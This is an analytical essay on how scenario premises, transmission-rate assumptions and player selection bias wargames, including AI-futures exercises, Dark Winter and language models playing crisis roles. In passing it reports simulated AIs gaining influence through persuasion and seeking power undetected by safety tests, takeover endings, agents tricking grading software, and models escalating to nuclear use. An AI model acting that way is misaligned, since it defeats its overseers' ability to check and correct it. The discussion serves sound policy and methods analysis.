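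Evidence from outside the company is mixed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the Army War College in July 2025 in which one team used Donovan, running GPT-4o. Donovan produced a plan that did not account for limits on resources. Half an hour into play, the team realised that the plan was flawed, but one member still deferred to it because "the machine said it was okay". The team nearly lost the game because of the mistake. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Donovan was poor at calculation and geographic reasoning. They warned the Army against being misled by oversold capabilities, but also against underusing the technology.

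Those problems may soon be out of date. GPT-4o was already an old model when Scale AI published its brief, and newer ones may respect resource limits far better. But people's habit of deferring to a machine could outlast any one model, and might grow stronger as the machines become more reliable. START found that wargamers cautiously support new technology but do not want "AI for everything" or simulation that replaces games centred on people. Wargamers also have a stake in the question, since their work depends on such games. The comparison Scale AI proposes would be more informative than either side's opinion if someone with no stake in the result ran it.

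## How the scenario limits what players can conclude

After the sponsor and director agree on a question, the designers write the scenario in which players will answer it. They decide what has already happened, how much time remains, who has a role, what each role wants, which options players hear about and when bad news arrives. Designers have to make these decisions because a four-hour exercise must start somewhere and leave most of the world out. But players cannot recommend a remedy that the scenario has already ruled out, and if the scenario shows a disaster caused by the lack of a particular remedy, they are likely to recommend it.

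### The opening of the AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's exercise begins in April 2027 in its forecast, *AI 2027*. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than any person. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and runs its own copy. Research is speeding up on both sides. On its *About Us* page, the team says it considers this the last point in the forecast that is anywhere near a robust prediction. The team thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before then, and that no company will soon be secure enough to keep China out.

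This opening settles several disputed questions in advance, so players cannot find that AI progress stalls in 2026, that early regulation works or that better security keeps the weights safe. Most runs end with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. That is some evidence of what people in these roles would do once AI has started to speed up AI research, but very little evidence that AI will reach that stage by 2027, because every run assumes it. The opening does not determine every outcome, since Taiwan is invaded in some runs and a world war breaks out in a few.

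The time frame matters as much as the premise. One recent version started about nine months before superintelligence. In nine months a president can threaten a rival, seize a data centre or sign a deal, but a legislature will struggle to pass a complex law and nobody can build a chip factory. A short time frame therefore makes executive action look decisive and slower institutions look useless. Intelligence Rising's designers also chose fast progress.

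Designers also choose which actors exist. After one player published an account of the exercise, a reader objected that the future would probably contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because each copy's goals would depend on its instructions. One of the organisers replied that the game did have many AI factions, but that the five largest controlled about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. A takeover by one faction would be harder if computing power were spread more evenly. The organiser's assumption is reasonable, given how few companies own the largest data centres, but it is not a result of the game.

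The person who plays the AIs draws their goals from a set that includes goals the developers intended, goals they did not intend, and mixtures of the two. The organisers also decide how often each kind comes up. If they made harmful goals rarer, fewer runs would probably end in an AI takeover, even though no one had learned anything new about AI.

### What happened when different governments were alarmed

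The player who published the account had taken part in two variants. In one, similar to what the AI Futures Project calls Plan A, American leaders were far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect. They led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

In the other variant, Optimal China, the Chinese leadership was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs won easily.

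The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States has more computing power and international influence. If the United States proposes a pause, China knows that the Americans could otherwise carry on and probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore gains from almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A run, China could not persuade even Brazil to support a counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. If China proposes the pause, it has little to offer an American government and a leading company that do not fear a takeover.

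A useful hypothesis is that it may matter more which government becomes alarmed than whether one does. Anyone can examine this without playing the game, by looking at who controls the chips and what each side could do if talks failed. The two runs illustrate the hypothesis well but add little evidence for it.

The different outcomes could be due to chance. If the variants made no difference and humans won half of all runs, a single run of each would still produce a win in Plan A and a loss in Optimal China one time in four. The players also differed between the runs, and the goals drawn for the AIs may have differed too. In Optimal China, the main AI sought power within some ethical limits, and the American companies' safety tests missed this because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The humans might have won with a different draw. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures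 Project, thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try the variant again.

The player also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise, which used persuasion to gain influence early. More runs would reduce the effects of luck and timid play, but they would not show whether the persuasion was realistic or how likely the American government is to be alarmed and competent, because the organisers built both assumptions into the game.

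### The loop between exercise and forecast

The forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists wargames among its sources, alongside trends, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. It drew on more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people, and it now supplies the opening for new ones. If early players assumed that governments would react slowly, that assumption could pass into the forecast, then into the opening of later exercises, and reappear as a finding. When an exercise and the forecast agree, readers should not count them as independent evidence.

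Tabletop exercises also informed the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sets out Plan A in full. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, all AI research becomes public, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation, although it treats what happens after governments adopt the plan as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, wrote *AI 2027* for predictive accuracy and reported that they were not trying to reach any particular ending.

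They defend the method with an idea they call scenario scrutiny, arguing that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. This is a good way to find gaps in a plan. If its own supporters cannot write a believable success, that is strong evidence against the plan. A believable success is weaker evidence in its favour, because the same people invented both the plan and the reactions of everyone affected by it. Live players improve on this a little, since they can refuse a deal the scenario's writers expected them to accept.

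A variant that begins with a wise and capable American government still tests the plan under favourable conditions. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected to write an "endorsed" ending of this kind, with a playbook for the executive branch, around the time of its planned Washington sessions. Officials who play such a variant learn how the plan is meant to work, but they would learn how it fails only from runs in which the president is distracted, the allies cheat or the inspectors miss a hidden data centre.

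### Conditional findings

A conditional finding holds only if the scenario's premises are true, and it isn't evidence of how likely they are. Suppose ten groups of officials play through an attack by a rogue AI, and nine ask for a way to switch off the affected systems quickly. A report might state that nine in ten groups want a shutdown capability.

Let A stand for the attack happening, and W for a group wanting the capability. The exercise estimates P(W | A), the probability that a group wants it given an attack, at about 0.9. The overall probability follows from the law of total probability:

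P(W) = P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | not A) × P(not A)

The exercise supplies one of these numbers, but not P(A), the chance of an attack, or P(W | not A), the chance that a group would want the capability without an attack. The table shows how the total changes with different guesses for these two, with 0.9 held fixed.

| Chance of an attack | Chance of wanting the capability without an attack | Overall chance of wanting it |
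|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The ten groups could have produced the same result whether few officials or most of them would normally want the capability. Organisers could estimate how many would want it anyway by giving similar groups a scenario without an attack, but they could not learn the chance of an attack from any number of runs.

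Wanting the capability is also different from benefiting from it. The same formula applies if W is replaced with U, the event that the capability prevents serious harm, but the exercise provides none of the numbers for it. The switch might fail against an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere, and if there is no attack, someone might trigger it by mistake. If the chance of an attack is 0.05 and the switch works half the time, the chance that an attack happens and the switch stops it is 1 in 40.

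A small chance of disaster can justify the expense of preparing for it if the disaster is large enough. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue in *AI National Security Scenarios*, their report on a workshop for Canadian officials, that governments would be irresponsible to ignore AGI or superintelligence even if it had only a five percent chance of arriving in five years. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends entirely on the probability and the stakes, which have to come from forecasts and technical research. The findings from RAND's rogue-AI scenario are conditional in the same way.

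### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

Players rarely keep a scenario's premise separate from their judgment of how likely it is. In two experiments published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll tested whether imagining an event, without receiving any new information about it, makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then thought its imagined winner more likely to win than the other group did. In the second experiment, people imagined a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team, and those who imagined a good season expected more of the team.

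Carroll's experiments show that imagining an event changes people's estimates of its probability, but not that it makes those estimates less accurate. Someone who has never thought about an AI takeover may start with an estimate that is too low. Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasting, found clearer evidence of error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes scenario exercises with specialists on Canada and Japan. The specialists considered broad possibilities, such as Canada holding together or Quebec leaving, and then worked through more detailed ways each could happen. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

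That cannot be right, whatever happens. If an expert gives Canada a 60% chance of staying whole and a combined 70% chance of breaking up in various ways, at least one figure is too high. Each detailed story had made its own ending more believable, but the experts had not lowered the probabilities they gave the other endings. Experts who thought openly and flexibly, who were generally the better forecasters in Tetlock's research, inflated their probabilities more than experts committed to one big idea.

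Players in an AI exercise do far more imagining than Carroll's participants did. They spend hours in one imagined future, arguing about it and watching it go wrong. The effect sizes Carroll and Tetlock found do not carry over directly, because football seasons and Canadian politics are familiar topics. Still, a player's estimate of AI risk straight after an exercise is a poor guide to the actual risk. Organisers who want such estimates should also collect them before play, and should ask for the probability of every broad outcome, including the dull ones, to check whether the total exceeds one.

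### Dark Winter and the transmission rate

A scenario's outcome sometimes depends on a single number. In June 2001 four organisations, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Studies, held Dark Winter, a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. Twelve prominent figures played the roles, with former senator Sam Nunn as president, and more than a hundred people watched. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) describes the players looking on helplessly as the disease reached 16,000 people in 25 states, and then 15 other countries.

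The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. The effect of such an assumption grows with every generation of infection. If N people catch the disease in the attack and each patient infects r others, generation n contains N × rⁿ new cases, assuming no one is isolated or vaccinated. If the attack infects 3,000 people, the third generation has 3 million new cases when r is 10, 81,000 when r is 3, and 24,000 when r is 2. Raising r fivefold, from 2 to 10, therefore multiplies the new cases in that generation by 125.

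J. Michael Lane, who once ran the smallpox eradication programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), called parts of the scenario "totally unrealistic". According to Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, he recalled that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people. The virus spreads only once symptoms appear, and by then most patients feel too ill to get out of bed. He objected especially to the assumption that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. Records of 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War give him some support, since each patient in the first generation infected a median of two others.

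The designers could defend their assumption that each smallpox case would infect ten others. The exercise script, the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), told players that a single case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, that 80% of Americans were susceptible, and that crowded cities and frequent travel would help the virus spread. Ten was below that historical range, and Dave Duffy reports in Backwoods Home Magazine that the designers considered it conservative. People who favoured mass vaccination could also point to real outbreaks. In 1970 an engineer with smallpox and an unusual cough infected 19 people at a hospital in Meschede, Germany. In Poland in 1963, 99 others fell ill before the authorities identified the disease.

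The typical post-war outbreak occurred in a population with more immunity than Americans had in 2001, so a median of two may be too low for a modern attack. The first-generation rate in those 51 outbreaks ranged from 0 to 38, so ten is not unreasonable at the start. A rate of ten over several generations is much harder to defend, because health workers trace contacts and the public becomes careful. The script's range of 13 to 20 fits a few severe outbreaks better than the ordinary ones.

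In *Unprepared*, the sociologist Andrew Lakoff gives a less flattering account of the choice. The designers studied 34 European outbreaks from 1958 to 1973 and modelled theirs on one in Yugoslavia in 1972. Lakoff says they chose it because its rate would produce a cascading crisis, not because that rate was the most likely. His account could be true even if the designers sincerely believed the rate was realistic. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) adds that the exercise borrowed the Yugoslav epidemiology but ignored the social conditions in which the epidemic developed.

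The rate mattered because the drama depended on running out of vaccine, and the script gave the country 12 million doses. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, a mathematical study, offers a rough check on how easily that stock could run out. It starts with 100 infected people and combines quarantine with vaccination.

| | Three infected per patient | Two infected per patient |
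|---|---|---|
| Day the response starts | 30 | 45 |
| Total cases | 4,200 | 1,548 |
| Doses needed, using the median of past outbreaks | 9.1 million | 3.3 million |
| Doses needed, 95th percentile | 29.4 million | 10.8 million |

If each patient infects two others, 12 million doses are enough even on the pessimistic estimate, although the response starts later. If each patient infects three, that supply may not be enough. Dark Winter assumed that each patient would infect ten others and that the attack would be larger.

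The options players were given and the bad news they received steered them in the same direction. An opening memo recommended four subjects for the first meeting, including vaccine priorities and whether to send troops to the Persian Gulf region. Controllers playing officials then briefed the players on possible policies. Only 1.25 million doses of vaccine remained by the second meeting, and none by the third. When a congressional committee chairman asked his staff how the players had finally controlled the outbreak, the staff told him that they had not. Lakoff writes that no possible decision could have averted disaster.

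Lakoff also reports that the designers steered players towards problems that biodefence specialists had already identified: too little vaccine, poor information about the spread of the disease, and no plan for coordinating federal and state officials. The lessons drawn from the exercise were much the same problems. Dark Winter therefore could not show that these were the country's worst weaknesses, though it could show how experienced people handled them. Some of that was informative, such as the quarrel over whether the president should take control of the National Guard from the governors.

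The vaccine shortage was real. The United States had 12 million doses, and the first deliveries under a contract for 40 million more were not due until 2004. The shortage was a good reason to buy vaccine, and officials could have learned of it from an inventory. The transmission rate mattered more in deciding how many people to vaccinate before any attack. The government relied partly on mock scenarios and models when it planned to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people in phases. Lane preferred to start with about 40,000 emergency workers and then vaccinate the contacts of anyone infected.

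### Whether progress is allowed to slow

The speed of progress is the assumption in AI scenarios most like Dark Winter's transmission rate. Organisations that publish several scenarios can avoid assuming a single speed, but they still choose which speeds to include. The table compares four sets of scenarios.

| Set | Scenarios in which progress slows | How the organisers treat them |
|---|---|---|
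| *AI 2027* | None. Its "slowdown" ending starts from roughly the same fast premises as its "race" ending | The AI Futures Project has considered adding an ending with longer timelines |
| Centre for Future Generations (CFG) | One of five | A full scenario with two endings |
| Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Canada's Privy Council Office | One of five | A lower bound that its authors call "highly unrealistic" |
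| UK Government Office for Science | Two of five | One with limited disruption and one with a lot |

In the Plateau scenario of CFG's *The future of AI*, developers run short of good data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose patience. The scenario ends either in a "bright winter" of cheap, useful tools or in a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using freely available models. A policymaker who reads both endings can ask whether a proposal would still be worth having if superintelligence never came, a question that *AI 2027* does not prompt.

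CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held its workshop in March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five speeds of progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition, which makes 30 possible scenarios. They chose five, focusing mainly on the more extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five assume superintelligence by 2030. They also merged a levelling-off of progress with continued fast progress, reasoning that nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last. The set therefore has no lasting plateau at a higher level of ability, though it does include a stall that they do not believe in.

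Choosing scenarios this way is a sensible way to find neglected dangers but a poor basis for judging what is likely. The main finding, that governments must prepare for a full range of futures including superintelligence within five years, was close to a premise of the workshop. CIGI's initiative exists to promote international governance of AI risks, and its authors conclude that such governance will probably be necessary. They may be right, but the choice of scenarios made that conclusion easy to reach.

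A set of scenarios can include one with slow progress and still be inaccurate. CFG completed its scenarios in April 2025, and its Plateau scenario has general-purpose agents still struggling with long tasks in 2026. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites measurements showing that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A slowdown is still possible, but it would now begin from a much higher level of capability. The office rewrote its scenarios for this reason and kept two in which progress slows.

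Selection also shapes these sets in less visible ways. CFG described nine features of the future as either present or absent, which gives 512 combinations, and discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It discarded, for example, a future in which anyone can download powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG said openly that it left this future out because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because the benign version is unlikely. A reader who did not know this could conclude from the scenarios that powerful open models always lead to disaster.

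The British scenarios leave out any new UK government policy so that officials can test their own ideas against them. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* acknowledged that its earlier set was "all challenging" as a result. One key finding of the 2026 edition is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm without government intervention. That condition is essential because the scenarios contain no intervention to compare with.

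Neither CFG nor the British office gives the likelihood of its scenarios. That avoids false precision, but readers may then treat each scenario as equally probable. If they do, adding a second catastrophe scenario to a set doubles the apparent weight of catastrophe. CFG also states as a key takeaway that futures without disruption are unlikely, which is a judgement of probability and needs its own evidence.

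The scenario sets also do not independently confirm one another. CFG kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to avoid commercial influence, but the group included Kokotajlo and a colleague from the AI Futures Project, who both co-wrote the CIGI report, and a researcher from RAND. People who study the same subject naturally consult one another, and their advice may have improved the scenarios. But if all these organisations warn of a race between the United States and China, some of that agreement comes from a shared circle of advisers.

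The CIGI workshop is a small example of how the scenario affects what participants recommend. About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed the scenarios in breakout groups. For the stall scenario, they recommended studying the labour market, keeping skilled staff and sharing information between security services and companies. For a single superintelligence under American control, they suggested hidden archives that no AI could read, sanctions on its owner and a "new UN". The groups contained different people, which explains some of the contrast. But officials who heard only one group's advice would have left with very different recommendations from those who heard only the other's.

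## How the choice of players changes the result

Two groups with the same scenario and rules can still give the president opposite advice. Even after the scenario is finished, a sponsor can affect the result by influencing who plays. It can nominate players, advise on who counts as an expert or lend its name to the invitations. Organisers seldom draw players at random from the people who might face the crisis, so the choice of players limits what an exercise can reveal.

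### Who gets a seat

Most AI exercises recruit by invitation and then through personal networks. RAND did this for Robot Insurgency, where invitees recommended further players. This is a quick way to find people who know the subject, but people tend to recommend colleagues who already take it seriously. Girven says policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders have played in RAND's series. He counts more than 1,400 player hours across 52 runs, or about 13 people per run at two hours a run. In a group that small, two or three invitations can change the balance of opinion.

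Other organisers recruit by rank or office, as when a university invites serving military attachés. Clients who pay for a session, as they do for many Intelligence Rising workshops, can fill it with their own people.

Some organisers try to include people with different political views. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, ran five exercises on what would happen if an authoritarian candidate won the presidency. The forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI* quotes the center's description of the 175 participants, who included Republicans, Democrats, independents and veterans of the first Trump administration. Mixing parties guards against a one-sided discussion, but people who found the premise absurd probably declined to come. Sceptics might also decline an invitation to an AI exercise about a rogue superintelligence.

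Players differ in what they already believe about AI, what their professions stand to gain, and how well they can play people unlike themselves. These differences affect the result even when the sponsor does nothing, and a sponsor could exploit any of them.

### Prior beliefs in Two Moonshots

One RAND exercise shows how closely players' advice can follow their beliefs. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs in which players advised the American president. In the first turn, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks for direct government support.

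Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Players who put safety first recommended steps that could sacrifice some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures.

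All the players had the same two reports, but the reports did not establish whether China could meet its deadline, whether the company's claim was true or how long any lead would last. Players had to judge these questions for themselves, and a player who arrived expecting a race could easily conclude that there was one.

A small calculation shows how much the guest list could matter. Suppose that 80% of players who put China first favour speeding up American AI, and 20% of players who put safety first do. If s is the share of the group that puts China first, the share in favour of speeding up is:

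0.8 × s + 0.2 × (1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s

In a group of 12 with four China-first players, 40% favour speeding up. With eight China-first players, 60% do. Replacing four people turns a minority into a majority, although nobody has changed their mind and the scenario is the same. Reports that gave only each group's majority view would make opposite recommendations from the same game.

The percentages in that example are invented, and RAND's evidence for the link between players' beliefs and their advice has a weakness. Nobody assigned the players their priorities, and they voiced them in the same discussion as their recommendations. Some may have already wanted a race and stressed the Chinese threat to justify it. Organisers could check this by asking players privately, before the briefing, which dangers worry them most.

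Recommendations that both camps support depend less on who attended. Predd and colleagues report that players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, and to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. The choice of players is unlikely to explain this result, because someone who wants to race and someone who wants a treaty both need to know whether the company is telling the truth. The scenario did encourage this answer, because both of its crises depend on a technical claim that the players cannot verify.

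### When the players and the scenario both change

RAND has also run games about the economy. Sytsma and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, draw on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, using the scenarios "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". The players came from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game they warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers, and the report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

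These priorities are very different from those in Two Moonshots, where players argued about China, energy regulation and whether to give AI companies access to classified data. Because the scenario changed along with the players, the difference doesn't show that business and civil society leaders care about jobs while security experts care about rivals. Security experts would probably also talk about jobs if they spent two hours on an economic crisis.

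The existing reports differ in both players and scenario, so comparing them cannot show which one changed the discussion. RAND could test this by giving the Two Moonshots scenario to a group drawn from business and civil society, and the economic scenario to a group of security officials. If the business group still talked mostly about workers after hearing about the Chinese programme, the players would be the likelier explanation. If both groups talked about China in the first scenario and jobs in the second, the likelier explanation would be the scenario.

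Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, came closer to holding the players constant. In July 2026, it and the Windfall Trust brought 46 leaders from AI companies, organised labour, civil society and international organisations to Washington. It asked them to map two very different futures and find actions worth taking in either. Support emerged for using taxation and public procurement to share the wealth from AI, and for wider access to open-source models trained on local data. The participants disagreed about financing, how likely each future was and whether they were being ambitious enough.

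A proposal that appeals to people in both future scenarios depends less on either one, but it can still depend on who was invited. The groups Partnership on AI names do not include defence or intelligence officials, who might have asked what rival states would do with the same open-source models.

The choice of participants can also shape advice about their own role. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) combined five tabletop exercises with published research and interviews with people in business and civil society for *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, a report on what organisations outside government can do about AI risk. They found that organisations outside government were "well suited" to help manage the risks. This is weak evidence on its own, because people in most professions would say the same about their own profession.

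The detailed proposals are more persuasive because several would cost these organisations money. AI developers would document the case that their systems are safe and set up formal ways to escalate concerns. Insurers, investors and large customers would demand safety measures before doing business, and employers would plan for staff who lose their jobs. A company that asks for extra obligations on itself is less likely to be serving its own interests, although a large developer might welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Cibralic and colleagues looked for actions that were feasible under existing law, so the absence of new regulation from their framework is little evidence of whether the players wanted any.

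### Technology executives at the Pentagon

Players' professional interests are easiest to see when the players sell something. The US Army's AI Table Top Exercise 2.0, the half-day event with executives from 14 technology companies, was set in 2027. In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyberwar against American military networks. The adversary uses AI to launch repeated attacks, adapting to the Army's defences faster than human defenders can respond.

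Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that, after the exercise, Army officials were considering more autonomy for AI agents, especially in wartime. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, asked whether the situation should determine how much humans are involved. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told his team to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a policy on how much risk to accept from AI agents as a threat grows. The Army also planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and test them in two cyber defence units.

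Inviting such players makes sense because technology companies build and defend large networks, and Eubank said that many of the executives had struggled with the same problems as the Army. Officers who consulted only one another could easily ask for something impossible or spend years developing a tool that already exists. RAND made the same choice in an earlier "Day After" exercise for *Strategic Information Warfare*, in which senior members of the national security community played alongside representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries.

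The case against including these executives is that those whose companies sell AI agents benefit if the Army lets agents do more. Their position can bias them without any dishonesty, because people who have spent years building a technology usually believe in it and know its successes better than the problems it causes for customers. Pugh stressed that the Army would choose from tools industry had already developed, which these companies and their competitors sell.

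None of the 19 lessons Eubank wrote down was a product, and he thought changes to policy, staffing and organisation mattered more than any particular software. This is some evidence against a simple sales pitch. But a looser policy on autonomy would also make the companies' products more useful, so the lack of products on his list does not rule out the companies' influence.

The executives may also have added little to what the scenario already suggested. If attacks arrive faster than people can respond, any group of players has almost no option except some form of automatic defence.

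The Army could test this by repeating the scenario with players who have investigated failures of automated systems, or who have had to restore a network after a security tool wrongly shut it down. These players would know as much as the executives but have different interests. If they also recommended more autonomy, the executives' commercial interest would be a poor explanation for the original finding. If they asked for tighter limits, the Army would have learned about risks that the first group had less reason to raise. Either way, officials would need technical trials to learn whether the agents can tell an attack from ordinary traffic.

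### Whether senior players decide differently

Organisers often present senior players as a reason to trust a result. This assumes that elites, such as politicians and officials, make decisions differently from the public, which the political scientist Joshua Kertzer has examined. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, describe his study as a meta-analysis. It combined the results of many earlier parallel experiments, in which researchers ran the same test on elites and on ordinary citizens.

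In such an experiment, half of each group reads one version of a situation and half reads a version with one detail changed. The researchers then compare how much the change moved each group. If E₀ and E₁ are the shares of elites who support some action in the original and changed versions, and P₀ and P₁ are the shares of the public, the gap is:

(E₁ − E₀) − (P₁ − P₀)

Kertzer found a statistically significant gap between elites and the public in only 19 of 162 comparisons (11.7%), after correcting for the false positives expected from so many tests. According to the replication, this result held up in many checks. The two groups' views on foreign policy were also similar once Kertzer accounted for demographics.

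The result is useful to researchers who cannot recruit cabinet ministers, but it covers only how much players' choices shift when the scenario changes. If adding a stolen AI model to the scenario raised support for a military strike from 50% to 70% among officials and from 30% to 50% among the public, the effect would be 20 points in both groups. Yet most officials would support the strike in the second version, while the public would be evenly split. An organiser who wants to know whether theft makes people more aggressive could recruit either group, but one who wants to know what officials would recommend needs to recruit officials.

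The lack of a significant gap also does not prove that the groups respond identically, because elite samples are often small. If 100 politicians and 1,000 citizens each split evenly between the two versions, and about half of each group supports the action, the gap must reach roughly 21 percentage points to be significant on a standard test. An experiment of that size would usually miss a real difference of ten points. Combining many experiments helps show that large gaps are uncommon, but smaller ones could still matter in a close decision.

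Kertzer's abstract attributes many of the differences in attitudes more to elites' basic demographics than to their expertise. *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, restates this as elites arguing from class and demographic biases, and concludes that expertise is worth less than people assume. This suggests that when senior people with similar backgrounds agree in an exercise, those backgrounds may be part of the reason. But the blog's conclusion goes too far for technical questions. Ordinary citizens may share elites' opinions on foreign policy without knowing how quickly an intruder could copy a model's weights, or which official has the legal power to close a data centre.

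Rank is also a poor guide to whether people will put their own side first. Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found all three groups similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. The experiments concern party politics, not AI, but if the findings carry over to wargames, an organiser would do better to ask what players stand to lose and how much they fear the other side than to rely on their titles.

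Researchers who use wargames still see value in senior players. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (2022), the source of the Stanford-linked definition of a wargame, advises political scientists on recruitment, bias and how far results apply outside the game. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, explains that Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, who wrote the paper, treat choosing players as one of five steps in building a game. They propose that elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than typical survey samples do. They also say that each design choice involves trade-offs and should follow from the research question, and they invite other scholars to test their claims.

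This advice is compatible with Kertzer's results if organisers choose players for a specific purpose. A game about how a government department would handle an AI emergency needs people who know its procedures, its rivals and the calls its staff would make first. Researchers studying whether a shorter deadline makes people more aggressive may learn more from several hundred students than from a dozen generals, because they can compare many groups. Even the right officials only approximate how people would act in a real crisis. Tecott points out that when a crisis could destroy cities and kill millions, it is a leap to assume that people would think and behave as they do in a game.

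### Playing someone else

Players also have to represent people who are not taking part. An American official can rely on experience when playing an American official, but not when playing a member of China's leadership. Tecott agrees with Lin-Greenberg and colleagues that it is hard to represent an adversary's thinking well enough to draw conclusions from it. Adding more Americans to the red team may not help much if they all learned about China from the same books and briefings.

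A well-known tribute to wargaming also illustrates this limit. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) cites a lecture by Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific in the Second World War. Nimitz said that officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan so many times and in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks surprised them. Even allowing for some flattery of his hosts, the games evidently prepared American officers well. But in years of play, the American officers representing Japan did not come up with a tactic that few of them would have considered using. Japanese players might have missed it too, since Japan adopted it late in a war it was losing.

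AI exercises add a role that is harder to cast. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one person plays AIs that become far more capable than any human, and no player has relevant experience of that. The player has to rely on theories about how such systems would behave, so an organiser who casts someone with strong views on those theories partly chooses how the AIs behave.

### Language models as players

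Using language models as players seems to avoid some of these problems, because they have no careers to protect, are available at any hour and can play any country. Researchers have tested how well they play, but mostly with models that are now old.

In a 2024 study called *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the teams' responses. The models' responses matched much of the experts' general approach but differed significantly on particular actions. The size and direction of the differences depended on which model the researchers used, and on whether it responded immediately or first wrote a discussion among the team's members. The discussions the models wrote were far too harmonious. Describing the players to the model as pacifists or as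 aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models used nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and none ever chose to give in to its opponent. Human leaders have avoided using nuclear weapons in every crisis since 1945, so the results are a warning against giving such models real authority but weaker evidence about how a human crisis would end. One model that showed restraint in open-ended games became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so a designer could make the same model look cautious or reckless by adding or removing a deadline.

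The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, have tried using AI models as assistants to human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can play allies or adversaries, advise the human players, introduce new events and decide outcomes. In a game in April 2025, six people worked on a geopolitical crisis, each with an AI assistant chosen from six personas. These included a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive course and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive.

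The personas affected the advice. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it supplied a detailed list. The Tactician, designed to focus on immediate problems, steered a player towards Ukraine's immediate role even though the player had not asked for a short-term view. Someone who prefers force can therefore choose a persona that also favours it and come away more confident. In other games the team modelled personas on historical foreign leaders, using public sources such as Wikipedia, and found that including personas could significantly change the course of play.

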